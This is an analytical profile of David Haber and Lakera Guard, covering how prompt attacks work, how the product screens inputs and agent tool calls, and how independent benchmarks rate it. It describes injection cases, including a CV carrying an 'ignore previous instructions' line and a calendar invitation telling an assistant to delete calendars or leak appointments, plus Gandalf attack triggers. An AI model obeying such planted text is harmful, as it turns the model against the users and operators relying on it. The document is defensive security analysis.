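# David Haber, Lakera Guard and the business of securing AI applications

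## David Haber, Lakera and the problem of prompt attacks

David Haber is a computer scientist who co-founded Lakera, a company with offices in Zurich and San Francisco that sells security software for applications built on large language models (LLMs). LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on text and can answer questions or act on instructions written in ordinary language. Lakera's main product, Lakera Guard, checks the inputs and outputs of these applications. Check Point, a larger security firm, bought Lakera in 2025, and by December of that year Haber was listed as "VP of AI Security" in the notice for Lakera's webinar *The Year of the Agent* (2025).

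Haber argues that LLMs have a weakness unlike those security teams know from ordinary software, and that companies therefore need a new kind of protection around them. He has an obvious interest in this being true, as do many of the people who have written about him, since most of the public record on Lakera comes from the company, its investors or its buyer.

### From autopilots to language models

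Haber has a master's degree in computer science from Imperial College London. Stackforce's *David Haber*, a recruiting site's copy of his career profile, gives the fullest set of dates. It lists him at Imperial from 2009 to 2013, at the London start-up Soma Analytics from 2014 to 2016, and at Daedalean in Zurich from October 2016 to December 2020. At Soma he worked on machine learning for health diagnostics that ran on the user's device. For part of this time he also ran Cognitir, a business that taught AI to companies and universities.

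Luuk van Dijk founded Daedalean in 2016 to build an autopilot that could replace the human pilot. Haber's profile lists him as the company's first employee and Head of AI. In March 2020 his title was Head of ML (machine learning), according to a press release preserved in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). He had just led Daedalean's half of a ten-month project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on how to show that a neural network is safe to fly.

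Some profiles overstate Haber's time at Daedalean. Introducing an interview with him in *Securing Gen AI*, the investor Citi Ventures gave him nine years there, which is impossible because the company was founded in 2016 and he left before starting Lakera in 2021. The number probably comes from an earlier post by the same fund, *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts*, in which Carbonara, Arnon and colleagues credited him with nine years in AI altogether. Haber also rounded up when he said in an interview for Pulse 2.0's *Lakera* that he and his co-founder Matthias Kraft had "spent the last decade building autonomous flight systems". The dates support a little over four years for Haber.

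Kraft, a physicist, had been Daedalean's Head of Visual Positioning. The third founder, Mateo Rojas-Carulla, had worked at Credit Suisse, Google and Facebook. Haber was chief executive throughout, while the other two swapped roles. In August 2022, ZenML's *Matthias Kraft* listed Rojas-Carulla as chief technology officer and Kraft as chief product officer. Two years later, *Lakera snags $20 million* (Goldman, 2024) listed them in the opposite roles.

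In 2022, Lakera was selling tools for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Its product MLTest checked vision models for failures that a good average score hides. In *Why ML testing is crucial for reliable computer vision*, Kraft (2023) gave the example of testing whether a model that detects speed signs still works if the sign is another colour or branches hang in front of it. Haber told Pulse 2.0 that the company started in computer vision in 2021 and "soon realized" that the security of LLMs would become a major problem.

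Lakera was well over a year old when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Lakera (2023) got this order wrong in the press release for its formal launch in October 2023, which described three founders who saw the rapid rise of LLMs and launched a company to fill the gap in security. On the day of the launch, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that MLTest was still on offer. The actual order does not discredit Haber, because he and his colleagues were already working on what a model does outside the conditions its builders tested, and LLMs brought them far more customers with that problem.

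### What a prompt attack is

A developer who builds an application on an LLM writes much of it as plain-language instructions, such as "answer questions about our products" or "do not discuss competitors." The application combines these instructions with the user's message and any documents the task needs, and gives them to the model as a single text. A prompt attack is text written to make the application behave in ways the developer did not intend.

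Such attacks are possible because the model has no enforced boundary between the developer's commands and everything else it reads. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), a Lakera research paper that Haber co-wrote, gives this explanation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes without a surname, has no product to sell and gives the same explanation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. An LLM predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far. Developers can train it to give more weight to their own instructions, or mark the rest as data, but the model still has no built-in distinction between the two. In David C's example, a recruiter uses an LLM application to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the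 interview, and the model may well do so.

Pfister and colleagues divide an attack into a payload, which is what the attacker wants done, and a trigger, which makes the model more likely to do it. In Gandalf, Lakera's public game, players try to make a model reveal a password, so the payload is always some version of "tell me the password". Players are more inventive with the triggers, which include ciphers, role play and attempts to extract the model's original instructions.

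A Gandalf player attacks directly, by typing to the model. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants text in an email, web page or document that the model reads later. Haber gave an example in 2023 on an episode of the podcast The Secure Developer, *AI Safety, Security, And Play With David Haber*, which is also the fullest public account of his thinking. An attacker sends you a calendar invitation containing instructions to delete all your calendars, or to send the attacker details of your other appointments, and your LLM assistant reads it. The attack doesn't depend on anything you type, and you may never notice it. Haber thought indirect attacks were much riskier than direct ones. The attacker doesn't need access to the application, only a way to place text where the model will read it.

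The podcast was a friendly setting. Its host, Guy Podjarny, co-founded the security company Snyk, which sponsored the programme, and Haber told Pulse 2.0 that Snyk's co-founders were among Lakera's investors. Podjarny still pushed back in places, and some of his objections were good.

Podjarny and Haber differed over terms. Podjarny was inclined to treat prompt attacks and data poisoning, the planting of bad material in a model's training data, as the same thing on different timescales. Haber distinguished between them. Poisoning shapes a model during training, whereas a prompt attack exploits a finished model in use. The distinction matters for defence because screening the messages sent to a model does not undo the effects of poisoned training data.

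### Comparisons with older flaws

Security engineers often compare prompt attacks to SQL injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into an input such as a web form, and a poorly written program passes it to the database as part of a command. Haber thinks the comparison is misleading because people don't converse in SQL, whereas they can talk to an LLM in any human language. Podjarny explained that SQL's fixed structure gives defenders telltale characters to look for, and that parameterised queries fix the problem by sending the command and the user's data separately, but that English has no equivalent of either.

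The paper Haber co-wrote two years later nonetheless describes prompt attacks as "similar to SQL injection attacks". The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because Pfister and colleagues are comparing causes, while Haber was talking on the podcast about how people interact with the system and what a defender can do. In both kinds of attack, the attacker hides commands in what should be data. David C strongly supports Haber's view on defence, calling the comparison dangerous because it encourages engineers to expect the same fix. Parameterised queries removed the root cause of SQL injection, but he thinks prompt injection may never have an equivalent solution.

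Haber prefers to compare prompt attacks to arbitrary code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run any program on someone else's machine. In this analogy, a prompt is a program written in English. Podjarny liked the comparison because engineers already know that hostile code does less harm on a machine with no network access and no secrets, so they should limit what an LLM can reach in the same way.

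David C would drop the code comparison as well. He sees the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone with less authority can trick into misusing its own. This comparison seems better, because hostile code runs as written, whereas a model may refuse an instruction, misread it, or comply on the fifth attempt. It keeps the useful part of Haber's analogy, the attention to permissions, without suggesting that the attacker has full control.

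Haber also compared prompt attacks to phishing and social engineering, in which the attacker deceives a person instead of breaking a machine. A phishing email has no fixed form, and Haber admitted that he sometimes has trouble spotting one. A prompt attack can likewise be phrased in many ways.

### Three sources of risk

Haber assesses the danger along three dimensions. Capability is what the model can do. Robustness is how hard it is to manipulate the model into departing from its intended behaviour. Integration is how deeply a company has connected the model to systems that hold sensitive information or carry out consequential actions. Podjarny asked whether integration was just more capability. Haber answered that capability belongs to the model in isolation and integration to its surroundings, and mentioned financial institutions that wanted LLMs to execute trades for clients.

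The calendar attack works only if the assistant can follow a complicated instruction, fails to detect that the instruction came from a stranger, and has permission to delete appointments. Of these three conditions, a company that rents its model from OpenAI or Google has the most control over the permissions. But companies have been granting their assistants more permissions, which weakens security. By 2024 Haber was telling Goldman about customers whose chatbots were connected to sensitive data and business-critical functions.

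In the later interview with Citi Ventures, he added that computers used to require a programmer, but now anyone can instruct one in their own language, so anyone can also try to hack one. By then he was speaking about AI agents, LLM applications whose whole purpose is to integrate with tools, for example to read files, send email or make purchases.

### What carries over from aviation

On the podcast, Haber described the problem he had faced in aerospace, which was how to make neural networks reliable enough for aviation. A network that is 96 or 97% accurate may be a good one, but the aviation standard he cited is a failure rate of one in a billion.

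The two figures also use different units, which makes the gap between them worse. Accuracy counts right answers per input, while aviation engineers count catastrophic failures per flight hour. A network that judges ten camera frames a second and gets 3% of them wrong makes about 1,080 mistakes an hour. Better training alone is unlikely to turn this into one disaster in a billion hours, so engineers have to design the rest of the system to keep a bad frame from causing a crash, for instance by checking it against other instruments or falling back on something simpler. Given that background, it makes sense that Haber is interested in protection around the model rather than a perfect model.

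EASA called its 2020 report with Daedalean "a first major step" towards a method for assuring systems that learn. Haber said that year, as quoted by Airscope, that "more work is required to bring neural networks to full certification". The biography in Swisspreneur's *Why Fortune 500 Companies Are Partnering Up with Lakera AI* (2025) credited Lakera's team with experience of AI systems "that can't fail". The 2020 report shows experience of working towards that standard, which is valuable and rarer in the software industry than it should be, but it does not show that the standard was met.

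The other idea he brought with him is the operating envelope. Engineers certify an aircraft for certain altitudes and a medical device for certain groups of patients, because those are the conditions in which they have tested it. For Haber, safety means that the system behaves as expected inside the envelope. Its makers can promise a good deal about that small range of conditions because they promise nothing outside it.

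This is also how he connects safety with security. Safety is the work of designing a system that is aligned with its intended use, and security is the work of keeping it aligned when third parties try to push it off course. Podjarny offered the case of a car's vision system that misreads a road sign. It may have made an honest error, or an attacker may have doctored the sign, but in both cases the system has left the lines its designers drew. Haber expects the two fields to merge as AI matures, and remarked that German, Spanish and French have one word for both. (French has two, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, and French aviation uses them for different things.)

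An operating envelope is far easier to define for an aircraft than for a conversation. Altitude can be measured, but the matching limit for a shop's chatbot would be something like "questions about your order". Deciding whether a message falls within that limit takes a judgement about language, and attackers try to mislead that judgement. They also search deliberately for gaps in the limits, a threat that aircraft don't face from the weather. Podjarny raised a version of this problem on the podcast when he said that an LLM has endless correct and incorrect behaviours, and asked what you would test. The challenges that Airscope listed for the 2020 aviation project included the difficulty of fully describing what a learning system is supposed to do, even though the system there was for visual landing guidance, a much narrower job than conversation.

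In reply, Haber suggested looking at the application instead of the neurons, because a given product has particular users and expected inputs, which narrow the problem. He had been discussing LLMs for children's toys and for sex toys, where a sentence that suits one product would be badly out of place in the other. He concluded that model makers could never decide for everybody what is appropriate. This conclusion favours Lakera, which sells protection to application owners, but it is reasonable. The experiments of Pfister and colleagues lend it some support, since applications with a narrower purpose were generally easier to defend.

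The reply works less well for an assistant that reads email, because anyone can send it any text. The natural place for an envelope is then around the assistant's actions. An assistant without permission to delete a calendar cannot delete it, whatever text an invitation contains, and software can enforce that limit as firmly as an altitude limit. But many useful actions are harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. Haber gave Citi Ventures the example of an agent that reads an email and then tries to forward it. He said a security layer must evaluate the action "in context and block or allow it accordingly", which requires another judgement about language.

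## How Lakera Guard works and learns from attacks

Check Point has renamed Lakera's products. Its *Introduction to AI Agent Security* calls Lakera Guard "AI Guardrails". AI Guardrails is part of a larger product, AI Agent Security, which also finds a company's AI agents and rates how risky each one's configuration is. Customers can still buy AI Guardrails on its own, and their software still sends requests to an address at lakera.ai. Lakera Red, which tests a customer's models and agents by attacking them, is called "AI Red Teaming" in Check Point's *Assess, monitor, protect and control your AI agents*.

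### One request from start to finish

Lakera Guard is a guardrail, which is software outside a model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions. A developer has to write the application so that it sends each exchange to the Guard API, a web service, and acts on the result, because Lakera Guard doesn't intercept anything by itself.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a refund. The application sends Lakera Guard the conversation so far and a project identifier. Each message has a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the customer, "assistant" for the model, and "tool" for anything a tool returned. Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* recommends making the call after the model has written its reply but before the customer sees it, so that one check covers both the customer's message and the reply. Developers can add an earlier call to catch an attack before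 the model reads it.

The project identifier points to a policy, which is a saved list of detectors with a sensitivity setting. A detector is a classifier that scores text for one kind of threat. According to its *AI Guardrails*, Check Point builds its own detectors from machine learning, language models and fixed rules.

The detectors fall into five categories. Prompt Defense looks for prompt attacks, Data Leakage Prevention for sensitive information such as bank account numbers, and Content Moderation for hateful, sexual or violent text. According to Check Point's *Configuring policies in SaaS AI Guardrails*, the detector for the fourth category, malicious links, flags any web address outside the million most popular domains, so a small firm has to add its own website to a list of exceptions. The fifth category, Agent Behavior Defense, covers what an agent does with its tools.

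The sensitivity setting runs from L1 to L4. At L1, a detector flags a text only when its confidence is very high, and each higher level lowers the confidence required. Higher levels therefore catch more attacks but also flag more harmless messages (false positives). The default is L4, which Check Point's *Policies* labels "Paranoid". Check Point warns that its default policy will probably flag too much for a live product, so customers have to choose a setting that suits them.

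In Enforce mode, the service returns "flagged: true" if any detector in the policy triggers. The application then does whatever its developer has programmed, such as blocking the message, asking the user to confirm, or just logging the event. In Detect mode, the service still records what the detectors found but always returns "flagged: false", so it doesn't protect the application from attacks. Check Point recommends starting in Detect mode to see how often the detectors trigger on ordinary traffic, then switching to Enforce at L1 and raising the sensitivity gradually.

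### The calendar invitation, step by step

An agent may do something harmful before it writes its final reply, so one check at the end is not enough. Check Point's *Screening Agent Conversations* describes a separate call at each step that screens only the newest exchange.

Haber gives the example of a calendar invitation containing instructions to delete every appointment. When the user asks the assistant what is on tomorrow, the model responds with a tool call, a structured request for the application to run a function, here one that lists events. The application sends the tool call to the Guard API, which flags nothing, so the application runs the function. The calendar returns tomorrow's events, including the attacker's invitation. Before passing these events to the model, the application sends them to the API under the role "tool". If the policy applies Prompt Defense to tool responses,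 the detector should recognise the invitation as an attack. The application can then discard it before the model reads it.

Suppose the detector misses it. The model follows the instructions and produces another tool call, to delete all events. The application submits this call too before running it, and a second detector, Dangerous Deviation, compares it with the conversation. Check Point's *Agent Behavior Defense* says that Dangerous Deviation flags a call only if the action is dangerous and nothing in the system or user messages justifies it. Dangerous currently means leaking data, widening someone's access or destroying something. Instructions in a tool response never count as a justification. Here the user asked only about tomorrow's events, so Dangerous Deviation should flag the deletion.

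The developer can also give the policy a list of permitted tools. If the assistant only needs to read the calendar, the developer can leave the delete function off the list, and Guard will flag every attempt to use it, whatever the invitation contains. It would be safer still not to connect the delete function at all.

Dangerous Deviation is harder to rely on. It is still in beta, and Check Point has tuned it to avoid false positives, so it misses marginal cases. Check Point's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026) announced its stricter predecessor, "Off-Task Action", in June 2026. That detector was for any tool call inconsistent with what the user wanted, whereas Dangerous Deviation ignores calls that are off-topic but harmless. Calls similar to what the user asked for will be hard to judge. If the request was "clear out anything I don't need tomorrow", a deletion is partly justified,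 and the detector has to determine how far the permission goes.

The second check also depends on the developer labelling text correctly. For applications that answer questions from documents, Check Point advises developers to send the documents as additional user messages, which Dangerous Deviation treats as trusted. An invitation sent this way would still go through Prompt Defense, but if it got past, Dangerous Deviation could accept the invitation's own instructions as justification for the attack.

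### Why Haber wants the check outside the model

On The Secure Developer, Podjarny compared this approach to managing staff. An employer limits which rooms people can enter and which records they can open, and doesn't try to install something in their brains. Haber broadly agreed, mainly because what counts as misbehaviour depends on the application, as in his example of two kinds of toy. He added that if model makers trained against every risk, their models might become less useful to the companies building on them.

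He also thought people paid too much attention to inputs. Some failures are hard to foresee from the question but obvious in the answer. For example, a request to summarise an account can look harmless, but the summary may include a social security number.

Haber made another argument for a separate security layer in a 2025 interview with Citi Ventures. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just drawn attention to open models, and the interviewer expected companies to use many more of them without knowing what had gone into their training. Haber replied that if a company's security team sets its policy in a separate layer, the same policy applies "regardless of which model powers the application". Some companies already put the check in a gateway that carries all their LLM traffic. Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard* documents a plugin for this purpose, so each service behind the gateway doesn't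 have to build its own guardrails.

Model makers could instead fix the problem themselves. Haber said in 2023 that he didn't count on this happening soon, if ever, but they have since made a lot of progress. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models on simulated web pages containing prompt attacks and rewards them for refusing the malicious instructions. Anthropic also adds classifiers as a second layer.

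Anthropic's May 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how much training and additional safeguards each contribute. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, training had lowered the success rate of attacks on the browser agent to 31.5%, from 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. The safeguards cut it to 0.5%. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

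These results support Haber's claim that a model needs protection around it, since safeguards accounted for most of the improvement in Opus 4.8. But Anthropic provided those safeguards, so a company using Anthropic's browser agent gets that protection without buying anything from Lakera. Haber's case is stronger for companies that use models from several makers, or whose rules are too specific for any model maker to know.

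### From Gandalf players to detectors

Haber told Podjarny that nobody could "solve AI security" and that defence would become a "data-driven game". Simple attacks are easy to filter out. In the rest, Lakera's team saw clear patterns but almost as many variations as attacks, which is a reason to train classifiers on examples instead of writing a rule for each variation. Gandalf has been Lakera's best-known source of examples.

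Lakera put the game online in May 2023, partly to teach its own staff about LLMs. At times it processed 50 or 60 prompts a second, and players got a message that Gandalf was tired and needed to sleep. Haber counted over half a million players that year. By 2025, Pfister and colleagues reported that more than a million players had submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses.

The game also labels its own data. To reach the next level, a player has to type the password into a separate box, so Lakera knows which attacks worked without anyone judging what the player intended. The box has to be separate because models make things up. Haber said players often emailed to report a bug when the game rejected a password that Gandalf had invented.

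Lakera collects attacks from Gandalf, public sources, security research and its own testers, trains its detectors on them, and ships the new versions to customers. Haber called this a "data flywheel". Check Point puts the database at tens of millions of attack data points, with about 100,000 added each day, and updates the detectors in its cloud service daily. Customers who run the product on their own machines get new detectors at least every two weeks. These figures count entries, which may repeat the same idea. Even in the research dataset that Pfister and colleagues published from Gandalf, about 12% of the prompts were duplicates.

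A more serious limitation of Gandalf as training data is that everyone who plays it is an attacker. A detector also needs examples of harmless messages, or it will flag too many of them, and the game has no ordinary users to supply them. Customers help fill this gap by reporting messages that the detectors got wrong. A new rival could copy the game fairly easily but would have a harder time getting reports from live applications.

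### The Gandalf experiment

From 1 October to 7 November 2024, Pfister, Haber and their colleagues ran a randomised experiment inside Gandalf. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users. Each player faced one of three OpenAI models, chosen at random, in one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser, or a chatbot meant to talk only about wizards.

After two easy levels, players faced three harder ones in random order. One filtered certain words, another used a second LLM call to check the conversation, and the third added a long set of defensive instructions. The final level combined all three defences. Only 2.9% of players beat it in the general chatbot, 6.3% in the summariser and 6.4% in the wizard chatbot.

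Those percentages probably make the combined defence look stronger than it was. They match the number of players who beat the final level divided by the number who had beaten all three earlier levels, a group that would include people who never tried the last one. The paper's appendix gives results by session, meaning one player's attempts at one level. With GPT-3.5 as the general chatbot, 19% of sessions on the final level succeeded. Across all combinations of model and application, the share ranged from 0% to 42%, but few players got that far, so the samples must be small.

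The researchers then tested whether the three defences stopped the same attacks. They took the last prompt from each session on the three harder levels, removed those that even a one-line instruction could stop, and ran the rest against every defence. Only 14.5% were blocked by all three. Blocking a prompt whenever any one defence triggered stopped 87%.

This strict rule also blocked a lot of harmless prompts. The team wrote 60 that were innocent but looked suspicious, such as a question about good ways to protect a password, and the rule blocked 38% of them. To compare defences with different strengths, Pfister and colleagues use a formula:

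V = (1 − λ) × security + λ × utility

Security is the share of attackers who never succeed. Utility is the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the developer cares about utility compared with security.

Suppose defence A scores 0.90 for security and 0.98 for utility, while defence B scores 0.97 and 0.85. A developer who weights them equally, with λ at 0.5, should choose A, which scores 0.94 against B's 0.91. A bank that cares more about security might set λ at 0.2, and then B scores higher, with 0.946 against 0.916. The two tie at λ = 0.35. Neither defence is better in general, so a customer can't choose between them using a single accuracy score.

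In the experiment, the strict rule scored about 0.75 with equal weights, and the best way of combining the defences scored 0.79. AI Guardrails also uses a strict rule, because one detector is enough to flag a message. The comparison is loose because its detectors mostly look for different threats, but every detector a customer switches on adds its own false positives.

Utility in this sense counts only blocked requests, but some defences do subtler damage. When the team gave GPT-4 the long defensive instructions, its replies to harmless prompts became about 15% shorter at the median. This is one argument for checks outside the model, which don't change a reply unless they block it.

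Pfister and colleagues found that ending a session after three flags would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all three defences. Most of the players behind these attacks had set off the defences several times before succeeding. The Guard API returns a verdict on the latest exchange, so an application using this rule would have to count the flags itself.

How often the combined defence wrongly blocks ordinary users depends heavily on what they talk about. With GPT-4, it wrongly blocked 1.9% of general prompts and 26.3% of suspicious-looking ones. If each message carries the same independent risk of being wrongly flagged, the three-flag rule would cut off about 0.6% of ordinary 20-message conversations, but about 93% of those spent entirely on questions about passwords and ciphers.

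These results come from a game about passwords, played against models that are now old. The researchers tested simple defences built for the experiment, not Lakera Guard, and they warn against ranking them because they put more work into some than others. The experiment is good evidence for combining defences and watching whole sessions, but its percentages won't apply to a commercial product.

### The b3 benchmark for agents

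In October 2025, researchers at Lakera and the UK's AI Security Institute moved from studying chatbots to studying agents. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), which Haber did not co-write, introduced b3, a benchmark for comparing the LLMs that developers build agents on. Simulating a whole agent is laborious, so b3 uses "threat snapshots", each of which captures an agent at the moment of attack. A snapshot contains everything the model would see at that step, the place where the attacker's text is inserted, and a way to score the damage.

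The attacks came from a new version of Gandalf, in which players attacked ten imaginary agents at four levels of difficulty. Players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers kept the 210 that worked best across seven models and ran them against 34 models, five times each.

Models generally resisted attacks better when they reasoned before answering, but larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was among the most secure. More capable models tended to do better, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th in security, so a company choosing a model for an agent can't assume that the most capable one is the most secure.

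Bazinska and colleagues did not measure how well the models performed ordinary tasks, and they withheld the strongest attacks from the public dataset to prevent misuse. They also left out external defences to compare the models themselves. The published ranking therefore does not show how much a product like Lakera Guard would help, although developers can run the public benchmark with such a product attached.

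## What tests and critics say about how well it works

Lakera's best-known accuracy figure comes from a test it designed, the Prompt Injection Test (PINT), on which Lakera Guard scored 98.1% in June 2024. Lakera Guard leads the table of eleven detectors that Lakera (2024) published with the benchmark, ahead of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which scored 92.8% in February 2025. On its product page, Lakera advertises a PINT score of 97.7%, a delay of under 17 milliseconds and a false positive rate of 0.16%, without saying when or how it measured them.

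### How PINT works

PINT consists of 3,007 English inputs. According to Lakera, some of the attacks come from public collections and others from its own database, including prompts typed by Gandalf players. Lakera hid some attacks in much longer documents to make them harder to find. The harmless inputs are chat messages, public documents and "hard negatives", innocent texts with wording typical of attacks. In one such text, a user tells the model to follow their instructions precisely, then asks for a translation from French.

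It is easy to mistake the score for the share of attacks caught. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, ran nine detectors on PINT, and every overall score in their results is the average of two rates:

PINT score = (share of attacks flagged + share of harmless inputs passed) / 2

In their run, Lakera Guard flagged 96.38% of the attacks and passed 99.18% of the harmless inputs. Its score of 97.78% is the average of those two rates, so a detector that flagged everything would score 50%.

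Lakera keeps the data private, although researchers and other vendors can ask for access, and anyone can run the scoring code on their own data. Its reason is Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Lakera argued in a webinar notice, *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, that developers had fitted their detectors so closely to the public benchmarks that a 99% score on one meant little in practice.

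That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders relying on a vendor that wrote the test, scored it and came first. Lakera says it never trains Lakera Guard directly on PINT inputs. But it does train its detectors on Gandalf attacks, and some of PINT's attacks also come from Gandalf, so the test probably resembles Lakera's training data more than its rivals' data. Lakera was generous to at least one rival, though. It gave Meta's Prompt Guard 90.4%, counting only that model's jailbreak classifications, whereas Li and Liu gave Prompt Guard 70.6%.

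### An outside test with a different result

Li and Liu, who work at two American universities, tested Lakera Guard against InjecGuard, their own free detector. Their main figures for Lakera Guard look much worse than the company's. Lakera Guard flagged 53.19% of attacks and passed 90.89% of ordinary harmless inputs and 87.61% of harmless inputs containing suspicious words. Its average of 77.23% was still the highest among existing specialised detectors, well ahead of the 63.81% for the runner-up, the second version of ProtectAI's detector. InjecGuard averaged 83.48%. GPT-4o, a general LLM given the same task, averaged 85.53% but took almost eight seconds per input.

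Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in attacks but rare in ordinary text, such as "ignore". An LLM wrote the sentences, each with one, two or three of these words. Lakera Guard let through about 80% of the sentences with three. Prompt Guard let through less than 1% of the whole set, which suggests that it was reacting to the words rather than to what the sentences meant.

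The 53.19% is Li and Liu's average of Lakera Guard's results on two very different sets. It caught 96.38% of the PINT attacks, as above, but only 12% of those from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect attacks. (The average of these is 54.19%, so the published figure seems to contain an error.) The study roughly confirms the score Lakera reported on PINT, its own test, but also found a serious weakness against indirect attacks, the kind Haber considers much riskier.

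One likely reason is that an indirect attack can be worded like an ordinary instruction. "Forward this to my accountant" is harmless when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email, and a detector can't distinguish the two from the words alone. Lakera Guard's current API takes a role label with each message, which should help, but Li and Liu tested the product as it was in 2024. Their own detector caught 68% of the BIPIA attacks, though it had the advantage of being trained on other examples from the same benchmark.

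The detector's version and its threshold, the score above which it flags a text, can also change the results. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, complain that developers often publish results without disclosing the threshold, or choose a different one for each dataset. They compare their own competing detector with Lakera's published scores instead of retesting Lakera Guard, but their complaint is reasonable and applies to Lakera's 0.16%. The choice of harmless text matters just as much. In Li and Liu's study, Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless inputs in PINT and 17.4% of those in WildGuard, a benchmark for moderation tools.

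Network delay probably explains most of the gap in speed. Li and Liu measured 710 milliseconds per request, while Lakera's figure of 17 milliseconds is more likely the time its own computers take to process one. A 2026 test from a server in the United States, described below, took 210 milliseconds including network delay, about twice Lakera's stated limit of 100 milliseconds for customers who care about speed. Customers can avoid most of this delay by running the product on their own machines.

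### Later tests that included Lakera

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a research centre in Paris, has been involved in two tests of Lakera Guard. The first, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), looked at harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, rather than attempts to take over an application. Lakera Guard flagged 66.5% of the requests when they were asked plainly and 77.8% when they were worded as jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. (The paper's summary table swaps these labels, but the results by category show that 66.5% belongs to the plain requests.) It also flagged 10.1% of harmless requests. It came eighth of eleven systems, behind six general LLMs that the researchers had asked whether each request was harmful.

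The second test is larger and more relevant. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells guardrails, compared 33 systems, including Lakera Guard with its default policy.

| What Waibl and colleagues tested | Attacks or harmful texts that Lakera Guard flagged | Harmless texts that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
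| Harmful requests | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| Harmful replies | 93.9% | 14.0% |

Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate for both prompt injection and jailbreaks. The general LLMs did much worse on prompt injection, catching at most 69.2%, although the researchers had asked them to look for harm, not injection.

The 81.9% false-positive rate is so high partly because Waibl and colleagues counted a text as harmless if the request inside it was harmless, even when jailbreak wording surrounded it. A detector for prompt attacks is supposed to react to that wording, so Lakera could reasonably call many of these flags correct. The 20.3% rate is harder to excuse because it comes from 300 plainly harmless requests without jailbreak wording, and no other system flagged more than 2.3% of them.

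The default policy is a likely cause, since Check Point's default is the most sensitive setting. If Waibl and colleagues used that setting, they measured what customers get without tuning. They didn't test how much a lower setting would change the results.

In the same test, a free detector caught almost as many injections as Lakera Guard, with far fewer false alarms. PIGuard, the successor to InjecGuard, flagged 92.1% of attacks and 0.3% of harmless texts. Part of its lead may come from overlap between its training and test data, because Li and Liu had trained InjecGuard on 546 of the 662 prompts in one of the two public datasets in this part of the test. Lakera said it keeps PINT private to avoid this problem. But PIGuard also did well on the other dataset, which isn't in Li and Liu's list of training data. It caught 99.0% of attacks there with 0.6% false positives, against Lakera Guard's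 99.5% and 12.8%.

Waibl and colleagues did not test agents, long conversations or real customer traffic, so their results provide little evidence about the newer checks on tool calls.

### Tests of similar products

Other researchers have tested similar products but not Lakera Guard itself. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025) covers guardrails from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and others, and concludes that stronger security often makes an application less usable.

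In November 2026, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob tested eleven freely available detectors on legal contracts in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*. They work at Ivo AI, which makes contract-review software. Contracts are a hard case because the model has to read untrusted text written by the other side, and because they are full of innocent commands about what each party "shall" do.

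The researchers used 683 contracts from their own collection and 510 from a public one. They split each contract into chunks and counted the contract as flagged if the detector flagged any chunk. At the vendors' default thresholds, the worst detector flagged 92.39% of the clean contracts in the first collection, and two detectors flagged every contract in the second. Splitting a contract gives a detector more chances to flag it wrongly. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of clean contracts that are 50 chunks long.

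A low false-alarm rate didn't guarantee that a detector could recognize attacks. One detector flagged no clean contracts, but when the researchers planted an attack in a contract, its score was no more likely to rise than to fall. None of the eleven detectors clearly beat a list of five simple text-search rules.

General LLMs did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged no clean contracts and always scored the version with the planted attack higher than the original. Heimann and colleagues also had a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read everything first and pass only what it flagged to Opus. This caught 90% of the attacks with no false positives, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything.

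These results show that a customer can't assume a false positive rate measured on chat messages will hold for long documents, but they don't show how Lakera Guard would perform on contracts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after comparing several types of detector and finding that the best one changed with the data and the threshold.

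### What the percentages mean in use

Suppose an application receives a million messages, 1,000 of them attacks, and its detector catches 98% of attacks. The 98% is an assumption, since Lakera's 98.1% is a PINT score, not a detection rate. The detector flags 980 attacks and misses 20. At Lakera's advertised false positive rate of 0.16%, it also flags about 1,600 of the 999,000 harmless messages, so only about 38% of the messages it flags are attacks.

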